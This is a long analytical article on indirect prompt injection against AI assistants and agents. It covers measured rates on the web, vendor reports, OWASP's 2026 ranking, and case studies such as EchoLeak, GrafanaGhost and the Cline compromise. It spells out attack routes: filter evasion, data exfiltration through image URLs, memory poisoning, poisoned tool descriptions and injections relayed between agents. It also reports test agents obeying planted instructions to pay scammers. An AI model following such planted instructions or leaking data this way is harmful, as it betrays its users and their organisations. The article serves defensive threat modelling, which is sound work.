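Unit 42's March 2026 report is the best evidence that some attackers do put effort into their injections. It describes 12 cases and 22 techniques. The scam page with the disguised text advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 separate injection attempts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed reviewer.

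Data destruction makes up 14 per cent of the aims in Unit 42's data, while the commands that Khodayari and colleagues counted made up only 1 per cent of their set. The categories differ somewhat, and Unit 42 does not report how many pages it examined or how many injections it found. It also grades severity by what would happen if an injection succeeded, so a personal website with a hidden instruction for AI systems to delete their databases is rated "critical", however unlikely any system is to comply.

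The security company Forcepoint published ten cases in the same week as Google's scan. Sewani writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that the company's researchers found them by searching for four trigger phrases. Some are plainly hostile, such as attempts to obtain a secret key and to delete what looks like a backup folder. Others are closer to pranks, including a hidden request for a poem about corn. Sewani infers from wording shared between sites that attackers are using organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates covering 95 per cent of injections, but their data did not show coordination. People copying a joke or a protest from one another would produce the same pattern.

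Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examines two campaigns that filled web pages with search keywords so that the pages would rank highly for particular queries and agents would find them. One page posed as documentation for a Python software library, with hidden text claiming that a $3 licence would fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid in the tests of four models.

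The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites they would trust for DeBank. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was also in the context. One accepted it alongside other sources that didn't include the real site, and another accepted it when it was the only source. Each campaign's result is a share of models tested on one page, so it isn't comparable with the 3.9 per cent of trials in Khodayari and colleagues' test. The DeBank results show that a model's answer can depend on what else is in its context.

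These companies' cases overlap, so adding them up would count some twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a site with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 and Zscaler both report a site designed to make agents buy running shoes. The overlap may mean that few such sites existed, or only that the companies search in similar ways.

### Why Check Point's rate is a thousand times higher

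Check Point Research measures different traffic, the prompts that its security products inspect. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point Research reports that the long ones made up nearly 1 per cent of observed prompts in May. One per cent is 10,000 per million, more than 1,200 times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

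Prompt length and timing explain very little of the gap. A long prompt can include several retrieved pages, but even 20 random web pages would have only about a 0.016 per cent chance of including an injected one. Even if all injections had grown as fast as Google's malicious category, the web rate would not have doubled in the seven months between the two sets of data.

The source of the text probably matters much more. Common Crawl archives public web pages, while the prompts in a company's AI systems include whatever its users type. Some users attempt jailbreaks, and some are presumably security staff testing their own defences. Other text comes from people with a reason to attack that particular company. Check Point's customers may also be unusual, since they bought a product to inspect their prompts.

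Check Point's figure also counts detections, and Check Point does not report how many were real attacks. More than half of the phrase matches in Common Crawl were harmless, and when real injections are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most detections false. The report's chart shows a median rate, but Check Point does not explain what the median is taken over, so the overall rate across all customers could be quite different.

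Check Point takes the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat, because long prompts are more typical of agents and retrieved content. That is plausible, but a change to the detector or the mix of customers could also have caused the fivefold rise in two months. The 1 per cent figure is best read as the share of prompts that one company's product flagged, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that a retrieved document contains an injection.

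### Applying the web rate to a deployment

The expected number of obeyed injections is the number of pages a system reads, multiplied by the encounter rate and by the share of injections it obeys. Suppose a research tool reads 100,000 random web pages a day, or 36.5 million a year. At the Common Crawl rate, it would meet about 294 injected pages a year:

36,500,000 × (9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000) ≈ 294

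If the model followed 1 per cent of them, about 3 would succeed each year. At 8 per cent, the rate for small models on plain text, about 24 would succeed.

Most of these would cause only a nuisance, such as a summary full of random numbers. In the combined set, 10 of the 11,722 pages tried to extract secrets. With the same mix of injections, the tool would meet such a page about once every four years and would probably not follow its instructions. All these figures would be higher if they included the injections that a phrase search misses.

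The result would also depend on which pages the assistant reads. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates outside the top 100,000, so an assistant that mostly reads well-known sites should meet fewer injections than the calculation predicts. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among some of the more popular sites, so a tool for job hunters or shoppers could meet more.

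The calculation doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the target. A coding agent that searches for the fake Python library is likely to find the malicious page near the top of its results, however rare such pages are on the web. A single malicious email exposes Dana's assistant to as many injections as about 124,000 random web pages would. The compliance rates from the summary test don't apply either, because the attacker can adapt the wording to the assistant's job and try again if the first email fails.

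Some systems attract injections because of the decisions they make. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting job candidates in their combined set. But a recruiting system reads mostly text from candidates, who all want a good score. Most CVs are never published, so injections could be thousands of times more common in CVs than on the web without a web scan detecting the difference. Web scans also miss most support tickets, private email and shared files.

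An operator who needs a rate for such a system has to measure it in the system's own traffic. Random checks by hand can't detect a rate as low as the web's. By a standard statistical rule, someone who reads n random items and finds no injection can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate was below 8 per million would therefore take about 375,000 clean items. For a sample that size, an operator would have to filter first and review the matches, as Google and Khodayari and colleagues did, and like them would miss reworded attacks. A smaller sample can still rule out a high rate. If 1 per cent of the assistant's incoming mail contained injections, a random sample of 1,000 messages would include about ten.

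## Counting the attacks that have succeeded

Many injected instructions reach AI systems and achieve nothing, and nobody has a good count of those that succeed. The largest set of records so far is the 7,714 entries OWASP used for its 2026 list of risks in language-model applications. Most of them describe software flaws rather than attacks. Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's vote of practitioners but twelfth in the records.

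### How OWASP combined a vote with a set of records

Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson (2026), who lead the OWASP project behind the list, explain the method in their own paper, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which is not an official OWASP release. They write that the project started with 20 candidate risks. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the project folded into broader ones. Practitioners scored each candidate for importance in a survey, which produced the first ranking.

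The second ranking came from four public sources. Three are databases of software vulnerabilities: the CVE register, GitHub's security advisories and OSV. The fourth, AIAAIC, gathers news of harms and controversies involving AI. Of the 7,714 records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Language models assigned each of these to a risk. One reviewer labelled 1,200 records by hand to measure how often the sorting was wrong, and a statistical model adjusted the totals for those errors.

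OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the records one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did this because they thought one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' collective judgement. The weighting matters a good deal for prompt injection, which ranked first in the vote and twelfth in the records. A plain weighted average of those ranks would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, which is worse than the score of any risk ranked second or third in both.

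OWASP's method, which blends scores instead of ranks, put prompt injection narrowly ahead. When Lambros and Wilson tried a simpler blend of ranks, sensitive information disclosure came first, so they report the two risks as joint leaders. Prompt injection's third year at the top of the list therefore depends partly on which of two reasonable methods is used.

### Who voted

Accounts differ on how many people voted. Invicti refers to the judgement of "hundreds of practitioners", and ReversingLabs reports similar wording from the OWASP document. OWASP credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing the 2026 edition. But Lambros and Wilson, who give the only account that describes the survey, put the number of respondents at about 29. The larger figure fits a count of everyone who contributed to the edition, including those who drafted or reviewed entries.

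So about 29 people supplied three-quarters of the weight. They agreed closely on prompt injection, whose rank in the vote had an uncertainty interval of first to second. A larger survey of the same kind of people would probably also have ranked it near the top, but a survey that reached people who run AI systems and don't follow OWASP's work might not have.

### How far the vote and the records agree

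Lambros and Wilson compared the two rankings using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts whatever agreement chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each sort a list of risks into a top, middle and bottom third. By chance alone, they would put a third of the risks in the same group. If they matched on 47 per cent, kappa would be about (0.47 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or 0.2. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

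The result was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data fit anything from slightly less agreement than chance to a moderate amount. The interval is wide partly because the records gave a usable rank for only 17 of the 20 risks and most of those ranks are very uncertain, as the five largest disagreements show.

| Risk | Rank in the vote (interval) | Rank in the records (90% interval) |
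|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an agent's stored memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of tool connections that use the Model Context Protocol | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Prompt injection could rank anywhere from fourth to eighteenth in the records. According to the OWASP document, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. The middle estimate does fall outside the top ten, but the data don't rule out a place in the top five. The gap between the vote and the records is probably real, since the two intervals for prompt injection don't overlap, but its size is very uncertain.

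Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking robust, because none of four other language models sorted the records better than the original classifier. This comparison tests only the sorting, so it cannot show that the 29 voters were right. It gives some assurance that the order in the records does not depend on which model read them, although all four models date from 2024 or 2025 and a current one might do better.

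The hand labels are also a weak point. The only reviewer was the project's author, who first labelled each record without seeing the models' answers and disagreed with their consensus 75 per cent of the time. After seeing the answers, the reviewer overrode the consensus on 553 of the 1,200 records. Lambros and Wilson attribute the disagreement to ambiguous categories and acknowledge that a second reviewer is needed. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the ranking reflects one person's reading of the categories.

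### Most of the records are not attacks

Of the 6,639 sorted records, 6,297 (95 per cent) came from the three vulnerability databases. Each entry in these databases describes a flaw that somebody found in a product, and it counts once whether the flaw led to thousands of thefts or none. A true incident count would leave out most of these entries, but OWASP and much of the coverage call the whole set "incidents".

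Many of the records have nothing to do with language models. The project searched the databases for AI-related keywords, which also returned records about facial recognition, hiring tools and other software that mentioned machine learning. About 38 per cent of the hand-labelled records fit none of the 20 risks, but the classifier used for the ranking assigned every record to a risk because it had no option for "none". Lambros and Wilson found that this inflated some totals but didn't change the order much.

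The rule of one risk per record probably matters more for prompt injection. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a file, the record could go under prompt injection, the method, or disclosure of sensitive information, the result. Lambros and Wilson report that their classifier put too many records under disclosure, which ranks near the top in the records. They also report that it often confused injection with the exposure of hidden prompts, because attackers use injection to expose them. When the classifier did choose prompt injection, it was right 93 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many injections it filed under other risks.

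### Do good defences explain the low rank?

OWASP explains the low counts by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti quotes OWASP's term "defense effect" and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working. Lambros and Wilson offer the same explanation in their paper but do not test it.

It could be true, since prompt injection is the best-known attack on language models, and a company that has heard of only one such attack has probably heard of this one. But a count of successes leaves out failed attempts, so ten successes could come from 1,000 attempts against strong defences or from 20 attempts against weak ones. Web scans give some support to the second possibility, that attackers may not have tried very often yet. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections that tried to extract secrets, and Google saw little use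 of advanced techniques. However, attacks aimed at a particular company would not appear in those scans, so this explanation is also unproven.

The explanation also fits vulnerability databases poorly. These record flaws that researchers find, and researchers tend to look for flaws where they expect to find them. Because prompt injection is well known, it should attract more reports as well as better defences, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

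Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them, which makes the explanation harder to accept. If that is right, the models' resistance probably isn't what keeps the count low. Limits on what a model can do after an injection might still keep it low, but in that case injections are succeeding without causing recorded damage.

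A proper test would compare similar deployments with and without a given defence and record attempts as well as successes. Security companies that inspect prompts for thousands of customers could do this most easily. Without such a comparison, any count of successful attacks is consistent with a serious risk, because a low count could result from people taking the risk seriously (the defence effect).

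### Do the databases miss prompt injection?

Lambros gives a different explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). On this view, the databases undercount prompt injection because CVE entries were designed to describe a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. In a prompt injection, the model is working normally and the trouble comes from the text it was given. There is often no faulty version to name or patch to release, and the vendor may deny that anything is broken.

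This is clearly right about systems that companies build for themselves. If a hostile email made Dana's office assistant forward a contract, nobody would file a CVE entry, because nobody else would have a product to patch. The company might never find out. Lambros points out that a model following a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer with no errors or failed calls, so ordinary monitoring would show nothing wrong.

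Independent evidence from published software supports Lambros only in part. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. They removed those affecting unrelated packages and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two people labelled each advisory using OWASP's 2025 categories. Their agreement (kappa 0.76) was much higher than that between OWASP's voters and its records (0.20).

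Prompt injection appeared in 18 per cent of the sample, ranking third behind supply-chain risks (44 per cent) and excessive agency (20 per cent), which is OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act. GitHub's advisories are also one of OWASP's four sources, so a database of product flaws can evidently contain many prompt injections.

Several differences between the studies could explain why one ranks prompt injection third and the other twelfth. Shifat and colleagues used ten categories instead of 20 and removed irrelevant software first. They also allowed several labels per advisory, and 37 per cent of the advisories received more than one. An injection that led to a leak could therefore count under both headings, whereas OWASP's classifier allowed only one label. That limit probably explains some of prompt injection's low rank in OWASP's records, though nobody has rerun the OWASP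 data with multiple labels to find out how much.

Shifat and colleagues also show how a database can include an injection without identifying it as one. GitHub's advisories have a code for the type of programming weakness but no field for whether a language model was involved. For example, an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software, carries the code for improper control of code generation. The code is correct, but it doesn't show that an attacker could reach the flaw through prompt templates and model output. A count by code would therefore group it with ordinary bugs of a kind that has existed for decades.

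Lambros's explanation is the better supported of the two, provided that it covers labels and private systems as well as the design of the databases. A defence effect could also be at work. But if Lambros's explanation is right, prompt injection's low rank in the records is no evidence that attacks are rare. Its first place in the vote doesn't show that they are common, either.

Lambros would spend first on risks that both rankings place high, then adjust for the operator's own exposure. This is sensible, but for prompt injection the operator's exposure could easily matter more than the rankings. An assistant that never reads third-party text faces little risk from indirect injection, wherever OWASP ranks it. Lambros also argues that limits on what a manipulated model can access are worth paying for whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth.

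### EchoLeak: a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot

Individual cases are more informative than the totals because they show what each record represents. EchoLeak is probably the best known. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, send private data to an outsider. The attack would work once the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if they never opened the email or clicked on anything.

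Copilot could read the user's mail, files and Teams chats, and it put the stranger's email in the same context as that private material. Microsoft had a filter meant to recognise injections, but Aim's researchers got past it by wording the email as though it were addressed to a person. Copilot's answer could then include an image whose web address contained private data, and the user's browser would send that data out when it automatically loaded the image. Microsoft restricted where images could come from, but the permitted addresses included Microsoft services that could forward a request to someone else.

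The missing boundary was therefore on outbound requests. Copilot needed to read private files to be useful, but nobody needed its answers to contact outside servers without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers before Aim published its findings, and said that no customers had been affected. Outsiders cannot check that claim, although no victim has come forward.

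Microsoft also gave EchoLeak a CVE number, even though customers had nothing to install. This is a counterexample to the strongest form of Lambros's argument. A vendor cannot patch a model's tendency to follow instructions, but it can patch the software that allowed those instructions to leak data, and a vulnerability database can record that flaw. EchoLeak is also hard to classify under a single label, because it was both a prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive information.

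### GrafanaGhost: a flaw whose severity is in dispute

Incident lists compiled by hand avoid the sorting errors but contain few cases. Claw Times describes an OWASP round-up of eight incidents between 1 January and 11 April 2026. One is a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits. That case does not belong in a count of prompt injections because the model was the attackers' own tool.

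GrafanaGhost, also on the list, does involve prompt injection. Grafana is software that companies use to display operational data, such as server logs and business figures, and it includes an AI assistant. In April 2026 Noma Security reported that an outsider could plant instructions in data that the assistant would later read. Those instructions could make the assistant leak information through the address of an image, much as Copilot could be made to do. Grafana had a check meant to block images from outside, but a flaw let some external addresses pass as internal ones.

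Noma said the attack ran silently and needed no action from the user, and press reports repeated this. Grafana Labs, which makes the software, rejected that description. It said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned that they were malicious. The company patched the image component and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that data had leaked from its cloud service.

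Both companies have an interest in their own version, since Noma sells security for AI systems and Grafana Labs sells the product. They agree that the image check was faulty and that the patch was needed. They disagree about how readily the assistant followed the injected instructions, which an outside team could settle by testing the old version. Until one does, GrafanaGhost is best counted as a demonstrated flaw with no known victim rather than a breach.

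### Claude for Chrome: an attack on an agent without an injection

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as four versions of one flaw. The first attack involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which can read and act on the pages a user has open. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

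Claude's extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check that the click came from the user, so another extension could forge one. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, because the user would then see no sign of the reading.

This was a researcher's demonstration, and it was not a prompt injection, because the model did not mistake anyone's text for an instruction. The extension, which is ordinary software, lacked a check and accepted a forged request for a genuine built-in task, which the model carried out. Neither a better-trained model nor a filter for hostile text would have helped.

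The case still matters to someone assessing an agent because, as with prompt injection, the damage depends on what the agent can read and whether it must ask before acting. But counting it as a prompt injection would make prompt injection seem more common than it is and suggest the wrong fix.

### Cline: a real attack with thousands of downloads

The February 2026 compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, did reach users. Cline's developers had set up a bot to sort the problem reports that people file on GitHub. The bot used a language model to read every new report, and it could run commands on the machine where it ran. Anyone with a free GitHub account could file a report and so send text to the model.

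Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that someone could take over the bot by putting an instruction in a report. The bot did not hold the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, which should have limited the damage. But the bot's job and the publishing job shared a cache, a store of files that the build system reuses to save time. Someone who controlled the bot could alter the cache to get code into the publishing job and steal its credentials.

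Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, received no answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline's developers then quickly removed the bot and began replacing the exposed credentials, but they missed one that still worked. On 17 February someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and people or automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

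The known harm was mild because OpenClaw is legitimate software, though the victims had not asked for it. The same release could have carried a program that stole passwords. Cline's developers withdrew the release, revoked the credential and switched to publishing with short-lived credentials that the build system issues for each release.

Cline confirmed that the attacker had used a stolen publishing credential. The evidence that the attacker obtained it through prompt injection comes mainly from Khan, who says that somebody found the demonstration in a test repository and used it against Cline. The timing and the route are both consistent with that account. But the injection was only the first step, and the later steps relied on a shared cache and a credential that should no longer have worked.

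Someone who had to give this case one label would probably choose "supply chain", because the public saw a tampered package. The attack would then not be counted as a prompt injection, although an injection probably made it possible. It would also count as one record, the same as a flaw that nobody exploited.

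## Working out what an injected instruction could do in a given deployment

Cline's bot was dangerous because strangers could write to it, it could run commands, and it shared a cache with the job that published releases. Someone might have spotted this by listing what the bot could read and do, but would not have found it from an incident count or web scan. An operator can make such a list for any system before it goes live.

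### Four lists, then the paths between them

The operator starts by writing down four things.

1. Every source of untrusted content. A company's own database of support tickets counts, because customers wrote the tickets.
2. Every private data store the system can read, whether or not its job requires it.
3. Every action with an effect outside the model's context. Sending a message and deleting a file obviously count. Fetching a web page counts too, because the request goes to somebody else's server and the address can contain data.
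4. The credentials behind each action, including whose account it is, what else that account can open and when the access expires.

For each source, the operator then assumes the model will obey whatever it finds there and writes down the worst result each action could produce. The operator therefore doesn't have to estimate how well the model resists injection. This approach also fits the main recommendation in OWASP's 2026 list, which ReversingLabs reports is to build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when the model is fooled.

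The assistant at Dana's company has three untrusted sources: emails, shared files and web pages. Its private stores are Dana's mailbox, calendar and files. It can take four actions: send mail, edit the calendar, fetch web addresses and show Dana an answer. The answer is easy to overlook, but it counts as an action because Dana's browser may load images in it from outside servers.

Searching private files has no outside effect, so it isn't on the third list, but it is often the middle step in a path. For example, after reading a hostile email, the model can search for the latest contract and then send it.

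### Whose authority the assistant uses

The credentials matter because an injection lets the attacker use the model's existing permissions but doesn't add new ones. In David C's terms, the model is a confused deputy.

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). One of its hypothetical cases is a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every step.

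In another case, an agent that installs security updates has write access across the file system. An insider with no special privileges asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that a tool act with the permissions of the user it is working for. That would stop the insider, who has no right to delete the logs, but it would not protect Dana, who is allowed to read the contract and email people outside the company. An assistant with Dana's permissions can do both on a stranger's instructions and pass every access check, because the checks depend on the account, not on who wrote the instruction. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

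User-level permissions still limit the damage. If the assistant used a single service account that could open every mailbox, an email to Dana could expose the finance director's mail. The second list should therefore include everything the assistant's credentials can open, even what it doesn't need for its job.

### OWASP's three parts of excessive agency

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for a weakness that lets a model's bad output cause damage, whether that output comes from an injection or an ordinary mistake. Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list to third in 2026. In OWASP's release, Bargury called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident records agree most clearly. OWASP divides it into three parts.

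| Part | What is excessive | OWASP's example | Possible case in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A tool can do things the job doesn't require | A tool chosen for reading documents can also delete them | The calendar tool can invite people outside the company |
| Permissions | The account behind a tool can reach more than the job requires | A tool that only reads a database connects with an account that can change it | File search covers old contracts that Dana no longer works on |
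| Autonomy | A high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | The assistant sends mail before Dana sees the draft |

OWASP also describes an app that only needs to summarise incoming mail but uses a plugin that can send mail too. A hostile email gets the app to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. This works only if the plugin has a send function, the account permits sending, and nobody reviews the message, so correcting any one of these three faults would stop the forwarding.

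Autonomy is the newest of the three. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "excessive agency" as another name for running software with more privilege than it needs. Its note on the term covers functionality and permissions but not autonomy. Engineers were removing unnecessary functions and permissions long before language models existed, so most companies should already have people who know how to do it.

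Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency makes it less secure, because the system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. This may be true of an agent whose job is to repair software, but it is a poor reason to keep permissions the job never uses, since an attacker who takes over the agent gets those as well.

A bigger limitation is that "excessive" means beyond what the job requires, and Dana's assistant is supposed to read mail from strangers, search private files and send mail. Reviewers could remove every unneeded function and permission, and an instruction in a stranger's email could still get the assistant to find the contract and send it out.

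### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, looks at combinations of abilities instead. An attacker can steal data from an agent that can read private information, receive untrusted content and send data out. The agent is exposed even if its job requires all three. Dana's assistant has all three through email alone, because the inbox contains private messages and accepts mail from anyone, and the assistant can send email to any address.

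Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this kind of attack worked between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But someone who connects tools from several vendors may create the combination in a way that no single vendor can fix. Willison advises those users to avoid having all three at once.

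Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a payment. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work autonomously, and Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check.

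Meta applies the rule to Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant much like Dana's. Its developer could remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or B by keeping it away from sensitive data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

The two frameworks differ mainly in the harm they cover. The trifecta is about stolen data, while the Rule of Two also includes changes of state and sensitive systems, so it covers an injection that deletes a company's backups without sending data to anyone. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this broader coverage and called the rule the best practical advice then available for building secure agents.

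The Rule of Two also applies to a session rather than to an agent's whole set of tools. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web is still in the context at that point, so the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those systems, although Meta's example mentions only communication.

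### Why two properties can still do harm

Willison soon found a problem with the rule. Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe", but an agent with A and C can do harm without access to any private data. If an agent reads public comments and can edit a company's home page, a hostile comment could get it to publish a fraudulent payment notice.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, including one that holds no private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only where its actions can't significantly affect its user, such as inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

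On Ayzenberg's reading, the home page is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and may not run unsupervised under the rule. This reading is consistent, but it makes the rule harder to apply because somebody has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting the properties. A developer in a hurry may see that there is no private data and assume that B is absent.

The other pairs also carry risks. An agent with A and B cannot send or change anything, but it can still mislead its user. An instruction injected through an invoice might get the assistant to tell Dana that a supplier has new bank details, and Dana might then make the payment. Meta classes misinformation in an answer as a lower-consequence outcome, which seems to understate the risk when people act on the answers. An agent with B and C is only as safe as its list of trusted senders, any of whom could lose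 control of an account or forward a stranger's message.

Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it, and says that the rule does not replace least privilege. The rule works best as a quick way to spot a dangerous design, and an operator still has to trace the paths an injected instruction could take through a system that passes.

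### Paths that are easy to miss

Some assistants save notes from one conversation to use in later ones. Suppose Dana's assistant does this, and on Monday it reads a web page with an injected instruction and saves a note that copies of all contracts should go to an outside address. On Thursday, when Dana asks it to send out a contract, the software loads the note and the assistant may follow it. By then the web page is no longer in the context, and the instruction looks like one of the assistant's own notes. Memory therefore belongs on the list of actions for the session in which the assistant writes the note, and on the list of untrusted sources for every session that loads it.

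Memory also weakens the Rule of Two, which relies on a new session starting with a fresh context. If the software adds notes to that context from an earlier session that read untrusted content, the new session has property A from the start. Meta doesn't say whether writing to an agent's own memory counts as changing state, but it is safer to assume that writing to memory counts.

Tool descriptions can also carry injected instructions. The software puts the descriptions in the context before the user's request, so they can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. A third-party tool comes with a third-party description, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, makes such tools easy to add. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, that tools can send arbitrary instructions back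 to the model, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones. An operator who has already checked a tool should also find out whether its supplier can change the description without notice.

Other agents can pass on an injection too. Suppose one agent browses the web and hands its findings to a second, which can read private files and send mail. If the operator treats those findings as trusted, each agent counts as having only two of Meta's three properties. Together they have all three, because a hostile page can influence the findings. The operator should map connected agents as one system.

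This applies even to agents that nobody meant to connect. If an injection gets Dana's assistant to email a colleague in payroll, the colleague's assistant will read a message from a genuine internal address, and that assistant may be able to open salary records that Dana's cannot. The tracing should therefore continue until the output reaches somewhere no AI system reads.

Finally, data can leave without any tool call when software displays the model's answer. In EchoLeak, it could leave through an image's address. A link can also carry data out if the user clicks on it, or without a click if the software fetches links automatically, for example to show a preview. The operator should test every place where the answer can appear, since a link that is inert in one program may load automatically in another.

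### The office assistant's 12 paths

Three sources and four actions give 12 paths. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table ranks the paths by the same criteria, with 1 as the most harmful. The ranking assumes that the assistant uses Dana's permissions, has no memory and acts without asking.

| Action | Worst plausible result | Can the company undo it? | Rank from an email | Rank from a shared file | Rank from a web page |
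|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail | An outsider receives contracts, or customers receive fraudulent payment requests from Dana's address | No | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fetch a web address | Private text leaves in the address, over as many requests as it takes | No | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Show Dana an answer | Private text leaves in an image's address, or Dana acts on a false statement | Rarely | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Edit the calendar | Meetings disappear, or an invitation takes private text to an outside guest | Only the missing meetings | 10 | 11 | 12 |

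The ranking is a judgement, and another company could reasonably choose a different one. The ranks go up row by row because the damage depends mostly on the action. Once hostile text is in the context, the model can call any of its tools, no matter which source the text came from.

The source mainly affects how easily an attacker can reach Dana. Anyone who knows Dana's address can send an email and choose when it arrives. Someone who shares a file has to wait until a search retrieves it, although a file in a common folder might reach dozens of employees' assistants. A web page works only if the assistant visits it. If Dana's job were researching suppliers online, web pages might be an easier route than shared files.

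The calendar comes last because Dana would probably notice a strange invitation. But if the tool can invite outsiders, an operator who limited only the mail tool would still leave a way to send the same contract out of the company, in the text of an invitation.

The table also helps compare changes. Restricting outgoing mail deals with the three worst paths. Removing web access closes six paths, because it removes both a source and an action, but it leaves the two worst open. Adding memory would create a fourth source and a fifth action, bringing the total to 20 paths, so even a feature that seems minor would need a new review.

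### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

The agencies' guidance goes well beyond prompt injection and contains more than 100 recommendations. The strictest is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this rules out Dana's assistant, because it can open confidential contracts. Many companies will probably decide that such an assistant is worth the risk, but they can at least use the map to see what risks they are accepting.

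Much of the agencies' detailed advice concerns credentials. They want each agent to have its own identity, the minimum privileges for its task, and credentials that expire when the job is done. They also want software to check authorisation at every request, and illustrate the risk of not doing so with a customer-support agent that still relies on permissions granted at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components. They say an agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record what it did.

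They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks. They also want a human to approve any high-impact action before it happens, and the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. If the agent made that decision, an injected instruction could influence whether anyone reviewed its effects.

The guidance also recommends filtering out injected instructions and setting a clear priority order for the instructions in the prompt. It says input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. This is a fair description, because filters have to recognise an attack and a priority order works only if the model follows it.

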